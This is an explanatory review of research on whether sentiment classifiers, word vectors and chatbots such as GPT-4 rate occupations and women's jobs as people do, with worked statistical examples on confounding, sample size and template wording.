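If d were large and e close to zero, the score would mostly reflect how good a job seems. If e were large, the score would also depend on how powerful a job seems, and this could lower the scores of women's jobs even if people thought them better than men's jobs. The 20 jobs in the 2019 test are too few to separate the two effects, particularly if the two ratings are correlated.

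### Does describing a job as women's work lower its value?

None of the surveys can show that women's presence lowers a job's value, because a third factor, such as flexible hours, might both attract women and lower pay. In two sets of experiments published in 2026, researchers avoided this problem by describing the same job differently to randomly assigned groups of people. Because the groups differ only by chance, a consistent difference in their answers must come from the description.

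In *Occupational gender composition is related to occupational wages*, Taylor, Salim and colleagues (2026) studied management consulting, which people generally see as neither a man's nor a woman's job. Each participant in a nationally representative survey read one of three figures for the share of women among the workers (25, 45 or 67 per cent) and then suggested a salary.

The group that read 67 per cent suggested paying close to $1,000 a year less than the others did, according to UC Santa Barbara's *In the battle of the sexes, the pay gap persists*. Both women and men lowered the salary. Paula England, who co-wrote the paper, had found no effect on prestige in a study nearly half a century earlier.

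A difference of $1,000 a year is about $19 a week. Mechanics earn $95 a week more than secretaries, and nurses earn $603 more. On a salary of $100,000, the penalty would be 1 per cent. The experiment is therefore evidence of a small effect for this job. It does not measure how much such judgments add up in labour markets, where an employer's view of a job can influence its pay for years. It also changed only one number in a description, whereas people have long known that most nurses are women.

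Hart (2026), in *Are Occupations Associated With Women Devalued?*, varied two things that usually go together: whether most workers in a job were women or men, and whether the job called for communal traits, such as being caring, which people associate with women, or agentic traits, such as being assertive, which they associate with men. Hart ran the studies on US residents, using three occupations, and registered the plan for each study in advance, which prevents a researcher from choosing the most favourable analysis afterwards.

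With two versions of each feature, there are four descriptions of the same job. The salaries here are invented.

| | Agentic traits | Communal traits |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly men | $60,000 | $59,000 |
| Mostly women | $59,000 | $58,000 |

In this example, the suggested salary is $1,000 lower when most of the workers are women and $1,000 lower when the job's traits are communal. The two differences add up, so the suggested salary for the job that is feminine in both respects is $2,000 lower than for the one that is masculine in both.

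Hart found only modest evidence that either feature alone lowered the perceived monetary value of a job, but robust evidence that the two together did. This need not mean that the features reinforce each other. If their effects are equal and separate, as in the table, the difference between jobs that are feminine in both respects and jobs that are feminine in neither is twice as large as either effect alone. The estimate of that difference is less precise because it uses only half of the participants, but it would still be about 1.4 times as many standard errors from zero as the estimate of either effect, which makes it easier to detect.

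The two results differ mainly on whether the proportion of women in a job affects suggested pay by itself. Taylor and colleagues found that it did, while Hart found only modest evidence of this. People who read that most consultants are women might assume that the work calls for communal traits and suggest a lower salary partly for that reason. Hart specified the traits, which left less room for such assumptions.

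But Taylor and colleagues also checked whether the percentage changed how participants saw the workers, and found little evidence that it did. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because people could change their idea of what a job demands without changing their opinion of the workers. The two results may also differ because they concern different occupations, or by chance, since both effects are small.

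Varying the proportion of women tests devaluation more cleanly than varying the traits, because changing the traits also changes the work. Someone might sincerely think that assertiveness is harder to find than kindness and deserves more money. England and other supporters of the devaluation hypothesis would reply that people undervalue caring skills because they associate them with women. Hart's design can separate the effect of the traits from the effect of whether most workers are women or men, but it cannot show why people think communal traits deserve less pay.

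Both experiments measured money rather than warmth or standing. Participants in Taylor and colleagues' survey lowered the salary without clearly thinking less of the workers, and someone who does that might still describe the job in the same friendly words. A sentiment classifier learns from words, so it could miss this form of devaluation completely.

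## Do models rate jobs as people do?

Researchers can measure how a model rates a job in at least three ways. They can score a sentence such as "This woman is a nurse" with a sentiment classifier, compare the word vector for "nurse" with the vectors for words such as "powerful" and "honest", or ask a chatbot to rate nurses from 0 to 100. Researchers have compared word vectors and chatbot ratings with surveys of the public and found moderate to strong agreement, but so far they have compared sentiment scores only with pay.

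Good results for one method don't carry over to another. A chatbot that rates nurses answers a question about a job, whereas a sentiment classifier estimates the attitude a text expresses. Two measurements of the same chatbot can also disagree, as Fuentes and Mueller found when they compared signals inside chatbots with the chatbots' answers.

### BERT's scores and weekly pay

Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi plotted BERT's average score for each job that had earnings data against median weekly earnings in the United States. The scores tended to rise with pay, with some outliers, but the paper gives no correlation coefficient. They call the analysis rough, partly because some jobs don't match an official category, but suggest that BERT may have learned society's view of these occupations.

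Pay is a poor substitute for that view. In American data from around 1990, an occupation's income had a correlation of 0.73 with its prestige, according to Jiang (2025), in *The Cultural Devaluation of Feminized Work*. Suppose the same was true of the jobs in the plot, and that BERT's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with pay. The correlation between BERT's scores and prestige could then lie anywhere between the two values of

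0.5 × 0.73 ± √((1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.73²)) = 0.37 ± 0.59

which are −0.23 and 0.96. BERT could rank jobs almost exactly as the public does, or slightly in reverse, and its correlation with pay would be the same.

No one appears to have published a study correlating classifier scores with survey ratings of the same jobs. The usual explanation for BERT's ranking of scientists above truck drivers, that sentiment scores reflect what people think of jobs, has therefore not been tested directly.

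A profession can apparently keep its prestige while sentiment towards it worsens. Baruah and colleagues tracked sentiment towards professions in film and television subtitles over time, and found the least favourable trend for doctors, followed by lawyers. Yet *A Technological Construction of Society* (Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands, 2024) used a 2022 British survey to rank 580 job titles by prestige, and cardiologists came first and general practitioners fifth.

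That British survey would be a good benchmark for a sentiment classifier because it measured prestige and social value separately. One could score "This person is a ..." for every occupation in the survey and see which of the two ratings the scores correlate with more strongly.

### Gender and status in word vectors

To measure gender typing in word vectors, researchers often build a gender axis from words such as "she" and "he":

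g = average vector of female words − average vector of male words

gender typing = v·g / (|v| |g|)

Here v is a job's vector. The result lies between −1 and 1 and is positive if v is closer to the female words.

In 2017, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan found that the gender associations of 50 occupation words closely matched the share of women in those jobs. In 2018, Nikhil Garg, Londa Schiebinger and colleagues studied word vectors from different decades and, according to Jiang, found that gender associations had weakened as more women took paid work.

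The match is not always close. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.364 between female share and female typing in Japanese texts from 1900 to 1998, which means that female share accounts for only about 13 per cent of the variation in gender typing.

Word vectors also contain information about status. *The presence of occupational structure in online texts* (2020) derived a scale of occupations from web text alone and compared it with an index based on education and income. The two rankings agreed on the order of 75 per cent of pairs of occupations, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so here it is about 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50.

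The scale reflected knowledge and power but did not visibly reflect wages, which is another reason to look beyond pay when explaining BERT's scores. But an index of education and income doesn't measure what people think of a job, so it can't show whether the vectors match public opinion.

### A century of American English

Jiang compared word vectors with public opinion, then used the vectors to test the devaluation hypothesis. Jiang trained the vectors on 127 billion words of American English. Almost all of these came from Google's collection of digitised books, for 1900 to 2009, and about a billion came from a collection that runs to 2019 and balances fiction, magazines, newspapers, scripts and other genres. Each decade in each collection had its own set of vectors, covering 238 occupations.

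Besides the gender axis, Jiang built four axes for the value of a job, each from pairs of opposite words. The pairs included "honest" and "dishonest" for evaluation (how good a job seems), "powerful" and "powerless" for potency (how powerful it seems), "fast" and "slow" for activity (how lively it seems), and "esteemed" and "lowly" for general prestige.

The gender measure agreed well with the census. In the 1980s, its correlation with the share of women in each job was above 0.7 for both professional and service jobs. Accountants were an exception, because the text associated the job with men even though about half of accountants were women and survey respondents called the job gender-neutral. Laboratory tests of people's implicit associations also linked the job with men, so a model trained on text may pick up a stereotype that people don't report when asked.

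Agreement with prestige was weaker. Jiang used the text measures to predict American survey ratings from the 1960s and from around 1990.

| Text measure | Variation in survey prestige explained |
|---|---|
| General prestige | 43.5% |
| Potency | 20.4% |
| Evaluation | 11.7% |
| Activity | 11.6% |
| All four together | 44.9% |

An occupation's level of education alone explained 68 to 69 per cent of the variation in prestige. Word vectors are therefore a usable but rough substitute for a prestige survey.

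The figure for evaluation matters most for sentiment classifiers, because a sentiment score is closer to evaluation than to the other measures. The 11.7 per cent of variation explained corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34, so even a classifier that had perfectly learned how good each job seems in text would predict prestige poorly.

BERT may not have learned that either. It ranked tailors among its bottom three jobs, but in Jiang's vectors for the 2010s, tailors are on the good side of the evaluation axis. They are also on the weak side of the potency axis, which would fit their low score better. One job is very little evidence, but researchers could use Jiang's vectors to make the same comparison for most of the jobs in the 2019 test.

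### What happens when a job becomes associated with women

To test whether an association with women lowers a job's value, Jiang compared each occupation with itself in other decades, using a model of the form

value(i, t) = β × gender typing(i, t) + controls + a(i) + c(t) + error

where i is the occupation and t the decade. The term a(i) removes everything about an occupation that stays constant, and c(t) removes changes that affect all occupations alike. The controls measure how strongly the text associates the job with wealth and with education. A negative β means that an occupation loses value as its association with women grows.

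In both collections, Jiang found that potency and general prestige fell with a shift towards women on the gender axis (a negative β). In the smaller collection, a shift of one standard deviation (0.04) went with a fall of 0.01 in potency and 0.007 in general prestige, or 28 and 19 per cent of a standard deviation. Jiang gives roughly 28 per cent for both, but 0.007 is 19 per cent of the published standard deviation of 0.037. Evaluation did not change, and there was at most weak evidence of a change in activity.

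The causation could also run the other way, if jobs became associated with women because they had already lost prestige and men were leaving them. Jiang tested both directions and found that jobs lost value after becoming more associated with women in both collections. The reverse effect was significant only in the smaller collection, where it was weaker than the first.

A different problem is that part of the result may be built into the vectors. Jiang acknowledges that the vectors are relational, meaning that a word's position depends on its relations to other words. If words for power are closer to male words than to female ones, the potency and gender axes are not at right angles. Moving a job's vector a distance d along the gender axis then changes its potency by

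d × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the axes. This would happen even if nobody had begun to describe the job as less powerful. The measured effect is −0.01 for a shift of 0.04, a ratio of −0.25, and an angle of about 104 degrees would be enough to produce it. An effect of this kind would still reflect a cultural link between men and power, but it would be weaker evidence that people had changed their minds about the job. Comparing β with the actual angle would show how much of the effect it could explain.

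A job's gender typing also doesn't simply follow the share of women in it. Women's share of architects rose from 9.5 per cent in 1980 to 28.2 per cent in 2010, but architects were associated slightly more strongly with men in text from the 2010s than in text from the 1990s. Jiang found that gender typing was similarly slow to change in the best-paid occupations generally, and that the largest penalties were in low- and middle-wage ones. A study that used female share alone would include many jobs that had gained women without people coming to see them as "women's jobs".

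Finally, Jiang estimated that lower symbolic value accounts for 22 to 26 per cent of the link between a job being stereotyped as female and its lower hourly wages. This estimate requires stronger assumptions than the others, because any factor missing from the model that affects both a job's symbolic value and its pay could inflate it.

The most important result for sentiment classifiers is that evaluation, or how good a job seems, did not change. If a job can lose prestige and apparent power without seeming less good, its sentiment score might stay the same.

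### Asking GPT-4 what people think

The easiest method is to ask a chatbot to rate jobs. Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands did this with GPT-4, a leading OpenAI model in 2023. Much stronger models have since replaced it. Their list had 576 occupations and four other roles, such as student and homemaker.

In the United Kingdom, 2,429 people rated these job titles from 0 to 100 in March 2022. Half rated prestige and half rated social value, and each person rated about 245 titles. The researchers later gave GPT-4 each title 50 times and told it to answer as an average UK resident.

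GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 for prestige and 0.89 for social value. GPT-4's ratings were also higher, with a mean of 54.1 for prestige, compared with 45.9 in the survey, and 63.5 for social value, compared with 48.9.

GPT-4's ratings are higher on average than people's, so similar ratings can conceal a disagreement. People gave lifeguards 69 for social value and GPT-4 gave them 70, but 69 is 20 points above the survey average, while 70 is only 6.5 points above GPT-4's average. After putting both sets of ratings on a common scale, Gmyrek and colleagues therefore count lifeguards among the jobs that GPT-4 underrated.

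*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports a similar problem in another task, judging the quality of responses. Language models agreed with workers on the order of the responses but not on how high the scores should be. The paper recommends checking a model against the specific quantity one intends to report. So even if a sentiment classifier's ranking of jobs closely matched the public's, that would not make its score of 0.34 for truck drivers meaningful in itself.

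### Why clerical jobs fit less well

GPT-4's ratings correlated least with people's for clerical jobs, at 0.68 for prestige and 0.72 for social value. This could be because the ratings for clerical jobs cover a narrow range. Across the full list, people's prestige ratings run from 3 for human traffickers to 82 for cardiologists, and almost any method would put those two in the right order. Ratings for clerical jobs are much closer together, so errors of the same size change their order more.

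If GPT-4's errors are equally large for all kinds of jobs, the correlation within a group should be

r′ = ru / √(r²u² + 1 − r²)

where r is the correlation across all jobs, and u is the spread of ratings in the group divided by the spread across all jobs. With r = 0.92, a spread two-fifths as wide (u = 0.4) gives r′ = 0.68, exactly the figure for clerical prestige. For social value, with r = 0.89, a spread about half as wide (u = 0.53) gives 0.72.

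Office jobs could plausibly have spreads that narrow, so GPT-4 may not have any special difficulty with them. But professional jobs presumably cover only part of the range too, and their correlation for prestige was still 0.92. Comparing the typical size of GPT-4's errors in each group would settle the question. If the errors are no larger for clerical jobs, the narrow range is the whole explanation.

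The answer matters for gender because secretaries and many other clerical workers are mostly women. A low correlation doesn't mean that GPT-4 rated these jobs too low, since errors in either direction reduce it. To test for a bias against women's jobs, one could subtract people's standardised ratings from GPT-4's and see whether the difference falls as the share of women in a job rises.

The largest individual errors show no obvious gender pattern. GPT-4 rated the prestige of 60 job titles at least half a standard deviation too high, and that of 50 titles at least half a standard deviation too low. It overrated newer digital jobs, such as data miner, and charity collectors, whom it gave 58 when people gave them 32. It underrated lifeguards, ship's captains and several illegal occupations. Gmyrek and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 gives too much weight to formal qualifications and too little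 to a job's social role, which would fit the low rating for lifeguards but not the high one for charity collectors.

Different groups of people also rate jobs differently. GPT-4's prestige ratings were closest to those of white respondents aged 25 and over, and furthest from those of non-white men and of non-white women aged 55 and over. Telling GPT-4 to answer as a non-white man of 55 or older hardly improved its match with that group.

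All these ratings are predictions of what other people would say. A chatbot can predict that the public looks down on cleaners and still write about them with respect. GPT-4's training data may also have included decades of published prestige scales, so the model could have learned the occupational hierarchy from research as well as from ordinary writing. A small classifier trained on film reviews could not have learned it from that research.

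### Later chatbots

Other researchers have tried to turn this ability into a research tool. In *Developing an occupational prestige scale using Large Language Models*, de Vries, Hill and Ruis prompted commercial models to build four scales, each measuring a different aspect of prestige. They compared these with scales based on human ratings and concluded that the method can produce valid measures, though with important limitations. In a companion paper, *What do Large Language Models ‘think’ determines occupational prestige?*, GPT-4o rated the status of common occupations and then justified its ratings. Such justifications may help to generate hypotheses, but they don't necessarily describe how the model arrived at its ratings.

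No one appears to have repeated the British comparison with a model released in 2026. Newer models would probably predict survey results at least as well, but that wouldn't mean they treat jobs as people do in other tasks.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that two models responded to jobs differently from people. It tested GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) on a task from a 2019 experiment with 604 people. The task was to judge a "Person X" in a scenario that named a butcher, a firefighter or a construction worker. The job named explained about 1 per cent of the variation in people's judgments, 23 per cent in GPT-4o's and 66 per cent in Claude's. The two models also disagreed about which job called for the harshest judgment.

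These percentages may exaggerate the contrast. People disagree with one another for many reasons, whereas a model often gives nearly the same answer each time. When ratings vary little for other reasons, even a small difference between jobs makes up most of the total variation. It would be fairer to compare the differences in average ratings, in points on the scale.

### Beliefs about jobs and the actual workforce

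When people's beliefs about a job are wrong, a model could follow either the beliefs or the facts. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, tested this by asking four language models whom the pronoun referred to in ambiguous sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late". The models pointed out the ambiguity only 5 per cent of the time. They were 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she" than when it was "he", and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male job when it was "he".

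The researchers then compared how often the models chose each job with people's beliefs about its gender and with US employment figures. For "he", Kendall's tau was 0.67 with beliefs and 0.50 with employment figures. For "she", the values were 0.49 and 0.46, but this difference of 0.03 means very little with only 30 jobs.

The study's design also favours belief ratings over employment figures. Kotek and colleagues used the belief ratings to choose the jobs, and paired a stereotypically male job with a stereotypically female one in every sentence. If they had instead paired jobs by the share of workers who are women, the employment figures might have predicted the models' answers better.

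A larger study found the same pattern in a more natural task. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, had ten language models write stories about people in 106 occupations, with 75 stories per occupation from each model. They identified the main character's gender from the name, then ranked the occupations by the share of male main characters. For all ten models, this ranking was closer to people's beliefs than to employment figures. The difference in tau ranged from 0.03 for GPT-4o to 0.12 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

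The official categories may account for part of this difference. "Writer" and "author" have separate belief ratings but share one employment figure, so the employment figures can't predict a difference between them. The ten models also come from only three companies, and both studies use belief ratings from the same 2003 survey. The evidence slightly favours beliefs over employment figures, but the two are so strongly correlated that a model which follows one will roughly follow the other.

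The models also got the proportions of women and men wrong, though they ranked the occupations by gender roughly correctly. Women made up at least 80 per cent of the characters in 35 of the 106 occupations, while men did so in only five. OLMo 3's stories had a similar surplus of women. A model can therefore make most of its lawyers women and still follow the stereotype, if it makes an even larger share of its nurses women.

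Age is a clearer example of text and images not matching the facts. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, *Nature*, 2025) compared the ages of women and men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. Women looked younger than men across occupations and other social roles, although US census data showed no systematic age difference in the workforce. In an experiment with 459 people, searching Google for images of occupations strengthened the same bias in participants' beliefs and hiring preferences.

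Guilbeault and colleagues also asked 1,002 Americans to rate the status of 867 occupations. Images of higher-status occupations were more likely to show men as older than women. The age gap itself is well established, but its correlation with status was only 0.08, so status explains less than 1 per cent of the variation.

Text also contains an association between men and older age. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, the more strongly a social category was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87. This complicates the sentence pairs in the 2019 test, because replacing "man" with "woman" may also lower the age the model associates with the person, and a young pilot may not get the same score as an experienced one. Adding an age to both sentences, as in "This 50-year-old woman is a pilot", would help separate the effects of gender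 and age.

The association also affects what chatbots write. According to Nature Asia, the researchers had ChatGPT generate 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations, using male and female names, and the women were on average 1.6 years younger than the men. When ChatGPT evaluated the résumés, it rated older men above the female applicants. It had also given the women less experience, so some of the difference in ratings may come from the invented careers rather than directly from the names.

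## Can learned bias be told apart from real differences between jobs?

BERT's scores in the 2019 test tended to rise with pay, and language models link jobs to women or men roughly as people do. Neither fact explains why a particular job scores low. Clerks might score low because of a learned bias against women's work, their modest pay, or the words that usually surround "clerk" in text. Whether a test can separate these explanations depends on what it changes and what it holds fixed.

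### What swapping a word can settle

If two sentences differ in only one respect, any difference in their scores must come from it. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues apply this rule strictly. Replacing "boy" with "girl" changes only the gender, but replacing it with "woman" would also change the age, "lady" the formality, and "sister" the relationship to the speaker. They also warn that a classifier can pass such a test and still have biases that the test sentences don't cover.

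Swapping gendered words keeps the job the same, so it can measure the gender effect and the interaction between gender and job, at least for the sentences tested.

Changing "nurse" to "pilot" in a sentence can't show why a model rates the two jobs differently, because it changes many things at once. These include the topics that usually come with each job, such as illness and hospitals for nurses, and aircraft and travel for pilots. To find out which of these matters, researchers have to compare many jobs and adjust for the differences between them, and the adjustment can go wrong.

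### Six invented jobs

Suppose a classifier scores every job 0.5, adds 0.3 if the job is well paid, and does not use gender. Two of three men's jobs are well paid, but only one of three women's jobs is.

| | Well paid | Badly paid | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's jobs | two jobs at 0.80 | one job at 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Women's jobs | one job at 0.80 | two jobs at 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Women's minus men's | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |

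Women's jobs score 0.10 lower on average, but the gap disappears among jobs with the same pay. This doesn't show whether the classifier is biased against women's work or only reflects a real difference in pay, because that depends on why women's jobs pay less.

One possibility is that something else affects both pay and who does the job. Long, inflexible hours might raise a job's pay and also keep out people who look after children, most of whom are women. The causal diagram then has two branches:

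long hours → fewer women in the job

long hours → higher pay → higher score

In this causal diagram, the share of women in a job affects neither its pay nor its score. Comparing jobs with equal pay removes a misleading correlation between the share of women and the score, and the correct estimate of how much an association with women lowers the score is zero.

Under the devaluation hypothesis, the diagram is a single chain:

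association with women → lower pay → lower score

Suppose one of the two badly paid women's jobs would be well paid if men did it. Its score would be 0.80 instead of 0.50, and the average for women's jobs would rise to 0.70. Devaluation would then account for the whole gap of 0.10. Comparing jobs with equal pay, a mistake statisticians call over-control, hides this effect because the association with women lowers the score by lowering pay.

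The table is the same in both cases, so no analysis of these six scores can show which diagram is correct. In the devaluation case, the total effect of being a women's job is −0.10 and the direct effect, at equal pay, is zero. The direct effect shows whether the classifier adds its own penalty, while the total effect also includes any penalty it passes on from the labour market, so a full answer requires both. If employers underpay women's work, the low pay is both a real difference between jobs and the product of a bias, so "learned bias" and "real difference" are not always alternatives.

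Both diagrams are probably partly right. *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that female-dominated industries pay less than male-dominated ones that need similar skills or education, which is consistent with devaluation. It also lists flexible hours, part-time work and career breaks among the reasons women cluster in certain jobs, which fits the diagram with long hours.

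Adjusting for pay alone can reverse the sign of a gap. Suppose weekly pay is $100 for each year of schooling, minus $200 in women's jobs. At $1,200 a week, a men's job then requires 12 years of schooling and a women's job requires 14. If the score depends only on schooling and rises by 0.02 per year, the women's job scores 0.04 higher at equal pay. The classifier would appear biased towards women's jobs only because employers underpay them. Adjusting for schooling as well removes this error.

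### Evidence that could choose between the diagrams

Some of the evidence has to come from outside the classifier. The survey experiments that changed only the stated share of women in a job, or the traits it calls for, test whether associating a job with women lowers its pay. They suggest that this effect exists but is weak, at least for a single judgment about a single job. Following the same occupations over decades, as Jiang did with word vectors, helps show whether jobs lose value before or after they become associated with women.

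The arrows that lead to the score are easier to test because researchers can change a classifier's training data. They could swap "he" and "she" in half of the sentences about clerks in the general pretraining text, leave the mentions of clerks' pay unchanged, and train the model again. If the score for clerks rose, the original classifier must have been responding to the association with women itself. They could test the other route by editing the mentions of pay. This retraining is practical with small models similar to BERT.

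An easier experiment would use an invented job and a language model that can use background information. Researchers could tell the model that a "quillor" earns $60,000 a year and that most quillors are women, then ask it for the sentiment of "This person is a quillor." Changing only "women" to "men" would test for a direct effect of gender, and changing only the salary would test the effect of pay. A made-up word has no film titles or past associations to affect the rating, but an effect found with an invented job might not carry over to real jobs such as nursing.

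### How little twenty jobs can show

Without such experiments, researchers have to rely on correlations across jobs, and these are imprecise when there are few jobs. The usual way to calculate a margin of error for a correlation r over n jobs is to convert it to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

For a correlation of 0.5 over 20 jobs, Fisher's z is 0.549 and its standard error is 0.243. The 95 per cent interval for z is 0.549 ± 0.475, which converts back to correlations from 0.07 to 0.77, so the true relationship could be anywhere from negligible to strong.

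| Number of jobs | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 15 | −0.02 to 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.07 to 0.77 |
| 84 | 0.32 to 0.65 |
| 200 | 0.39 to 0.60 |

Gadhia and colleagues used 15 occupations in their stories but could have chosen from 84. They began with 284 occupational titles, removed those that are not ordinary jobs, such as "retiree" and "assassin", and kept the ones that occurred at least 500 times in part of the model's training data.

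Detecting a weak relationship takes still more jobs. A study needs about 194 jobs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2 at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Adjusting for other differences between jobs raises the number further. If pay, schooling and working conditions together account for half of the variation in female share, only the other half can help to separate its effect from theirs, so the study needs roughly twice as many jobs for the same precision.

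Adding more sentences about the same jobs doesn't solve this, and neither does testing more models if scores vary more between test items than between models. *AMEL* (2026), which studied how earlier messages affect language models' judgments, used 63 items and 12 models. Differences between items accounted for 6.6 per cent of the variation in bias scores, and differences between models for 2.6 per cent. Those items were not jobs, so the ratio may be different for jobs, but it is a reason to add more jobs before adding more models.

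### How much depends on the wording

The wording of a template can matter even more than the choice of jobs. When Seshadri and colleagues reworded 40 sentiment templates, the finding changed for 13 of them. They also examined a test about occupations, in which a model reads a statement such as "An accountant bought a car" and decides whether "A woman bought a car" is true, false or impossible to tell. The right answer is always "impossible to tell". The existing benchmark had a single template, which its developers filled in about two million ways.

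The difference in accuracy between female and male sentences was −0.114 with the original wording and +0.175 in the passive voice ("A car was bought by an accountant"). Using two million sentences did not prevent the result from depending on wording, because they all had the same form.

The sentiment results were more stable than the figure of 13 in 40 suggests, because 12 of those 13 changes only moved a result across the threshold for statistical significance, which a small shift can do. For two of the seven original templates, none of the six rewordings changed the finding. But *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) reports similar findings with more models and a wider range of changes to the sentences, so the problem is not limited to one classifier.

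One response is to use sentences that people have written. Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun (2022), in *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models*, collected sentences about 893 professions from Wikipedia. They shortened each one so that a pronoun could come next, as in "A silversmith is a person who crafts objects from silver where". They measured the absolute difference between GPT-2's probabilities for "he" and "she", and compared the results with those from short templates such as "The silversmith said that". They also replaced each profession with "person".

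| Version of GPT-2 | Template with job | Template with "person" | Wikipedia with job | Wikipedia with "person" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 0.173 | 0.120 | 0.051 | 0.024 |
| Small | 0.164 | 0.126 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Medium | 0.142 | 0.080 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Large | 0.175 | 0.131 | 0.038 | 0.050 |

Between 56 and 77 per cent of the gap in the templates remained when no job was named. Most of what looked like a stereotype about professions was therefore a general preference for one pronoun, usually "he". The other words in the template also affected this preference. Averaged over all professions, "he" was 1.5 times as probable as "she" after "The ... cried because" and 4 times as probable after "The ... drove because".

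The gaps in the Wikipedia sentences were much smaller, but that doesn't make those sentences a better measure of stereotypes. In the medium and large models, replacing the job with "person" did not reduce the gap, perhaps because the sentence still described the work, such as making things from silver. Also, most Wikipedia prompts probably ended in "where", the annotators' first choice, while the templates ended in "that" or "because". A pronoun may be less likely after "where", which would shrink the difference between "he" and "she" whatever the model had learned. Alnegheimish and colleagues caution against calling either method more accurate.

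In natural sentences, the words around a job title also vary with the job. A Wikipedia sentence about a dermatologist mentions diseases, and one about a silversmith mentions silver. A sentiment classifier might score the dermatologist lower because of the word "diseases", whatever it had learned about dermatologists. Templates avoid this problem by changing only the job and the person. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), a study of a Dutch version of BERT, uses template sentences such as "De man is een verpleger" ("The man is a nurse") to vary the person's gender, the grammatical form of the job title and the fit with the stereotype separately. Templates also need no human labels and take almost no work to produce.

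The remedy is to use many templates and put every job into every one of them. Chen, C R and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs*, explain why the full crossing matters. If a test's designer writes a different sentence for each stereotype, the wording and the stereotype change together, and either could cause the result. They chose 20 jobs done mostly by men and 20 done mostly by women from US labour figures, wrote 50 templates separately, and combined them all. For each job, they averaged the model's answers over the templates:

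effect of job s ≈ (1/50) × the sum over templates t of P(gender | s, t)

Averaging over templates can still hide large differences between them. Shrestha and colleagues measured how strongly the larger version of BERT linked words for character traits to men or women. For words about empathy, the gender difference was 2.49 in plain sentences such as "my mother is cautious" and 0.07 in sentences containing the word "personality". The average over all the templates was 0.99, far from both.

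The number of jobs and the number of wordings limit precision separately. If the gap between women and men varies independently between jobs, between wordings and for other reasons, the variance of the average gap is

σ²(job) / J + σ²(wording) / S + σ²(other) / (J × S)

for J jobs and S wordings. Suppose that each σ is 0.1. With 20 jobs and one wording, the standard error is 0.105. Raising the number of jobs to 200 lowers it only to 0.100, but 50 wordings with the original 20 jobs lower it to 0.027. With both, it is 0.016. More jobs are essential for estimating how scores change with female share, but they can't make up for having only one sentence.

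### What would a correct score be?

A precise measurement would still not show which scores are wrong. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, distinguish tests of facts about how the world is from tests of values about how it should be. More than half of the 37 sets of fairness tests they reviewed were of a third kind, which measures associations without specifying whether a model should follow facts or values. The 2019 job test is of this third kind. Its scores can be judged by at least three standards, which lead to different conclusions.

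The simplest standard is that every job should get the same neutral score, because the sentences express no opinion. It requires no survey or labour statistics, and under it the job effect, the gender effect and the interaction all count as errors. The scores must be neutral as well as equal, because a classifier that gave every job 0.99 would be wrong about every sentence.

Some differences between groups are real and relevant, which is the usual objection to equal treatment. Wang and colleagues found that a model that ignored group differences could score perfectly on 32 of the 37 sets of tests. They argue that such a model would make mistakes, for instance about US conscription law, which applies only to men. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models often contain information about such differences but default to treating everyone alike because that is easier.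 Ten models did significantly better when they were made to identify the relevant differences before deciding. The objection has little force against a neutral sentiment score, however, because a classifier can contain the information that nurses and pilots earn different amounts and still rate the sentence as expressing no attitude.

Agreement with public opinion is a better standard when a researcher wants to measure, for example, how favourably a newspaper presents people. The researcher may want a tool that recognises contempt in "He is only a clerk" and esteem in "She is a surgeon", which requires some knowledge of how readers regard clerks and surgeons. But by this standard, a prejudice counts as correct if enough people share it. Researchers must also decide whose opinion to use, since groups of people rate jobs differently.

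Sentiment scores can be compared with real working conditions because pay, injuries and hours are recorded. Someone who reads that a friend has become a miner might reasonably want to know whether that is good news. But the same standard also applies to gender. Female nurses in the United States earn 80 per cent of what male nurses earn, so a classifier that tracked pay perfectly would score "This woman is a nurse" below "This man is a nurse", which few people would accept as accurate.

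It is also unclear which facts the model should match, because it can match the share of women in each job without matching how women are spread across jobs. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-2 complete sentences such as "The woman works as a ..." thousands of times and compared the results with US labour figures. GPT-2 was fairly accurate about the share of women in each job, with a Kendall's tau of 0.63. It even overstated women's share in the most male jobs by 8.7 percentage points on average and understated it in the most female ones by 6.5. But the same completions were badly wrong about which jobs women do. Five jobs accounted for 41 per cent of GPT-2's women, compared with 17 per cent for the five most common jobs among real women. Kirk and colleagues leave open whether a model should reflect the labour market or correct for it.

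Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, prove that accuracy and even treatment conflict. Suppose a model answers questions that have two options, such as "male" and "female", and is right in a share a of them. The evenness of its answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, can then be at most

−a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

The limit is 1 at a = 0.5, 0.47 at a = 0.9, and 0 at a = 1. The proof applies to a single set of questions, so a chatbot can avoid the conflict by giving accurate statistics when asked about groups and treating people alike when asked about individuals, as Huang and colleagues recommend. A sentiment classifier can't do this because it gives each sentence one score, which can't both follow pay and stay neutral.

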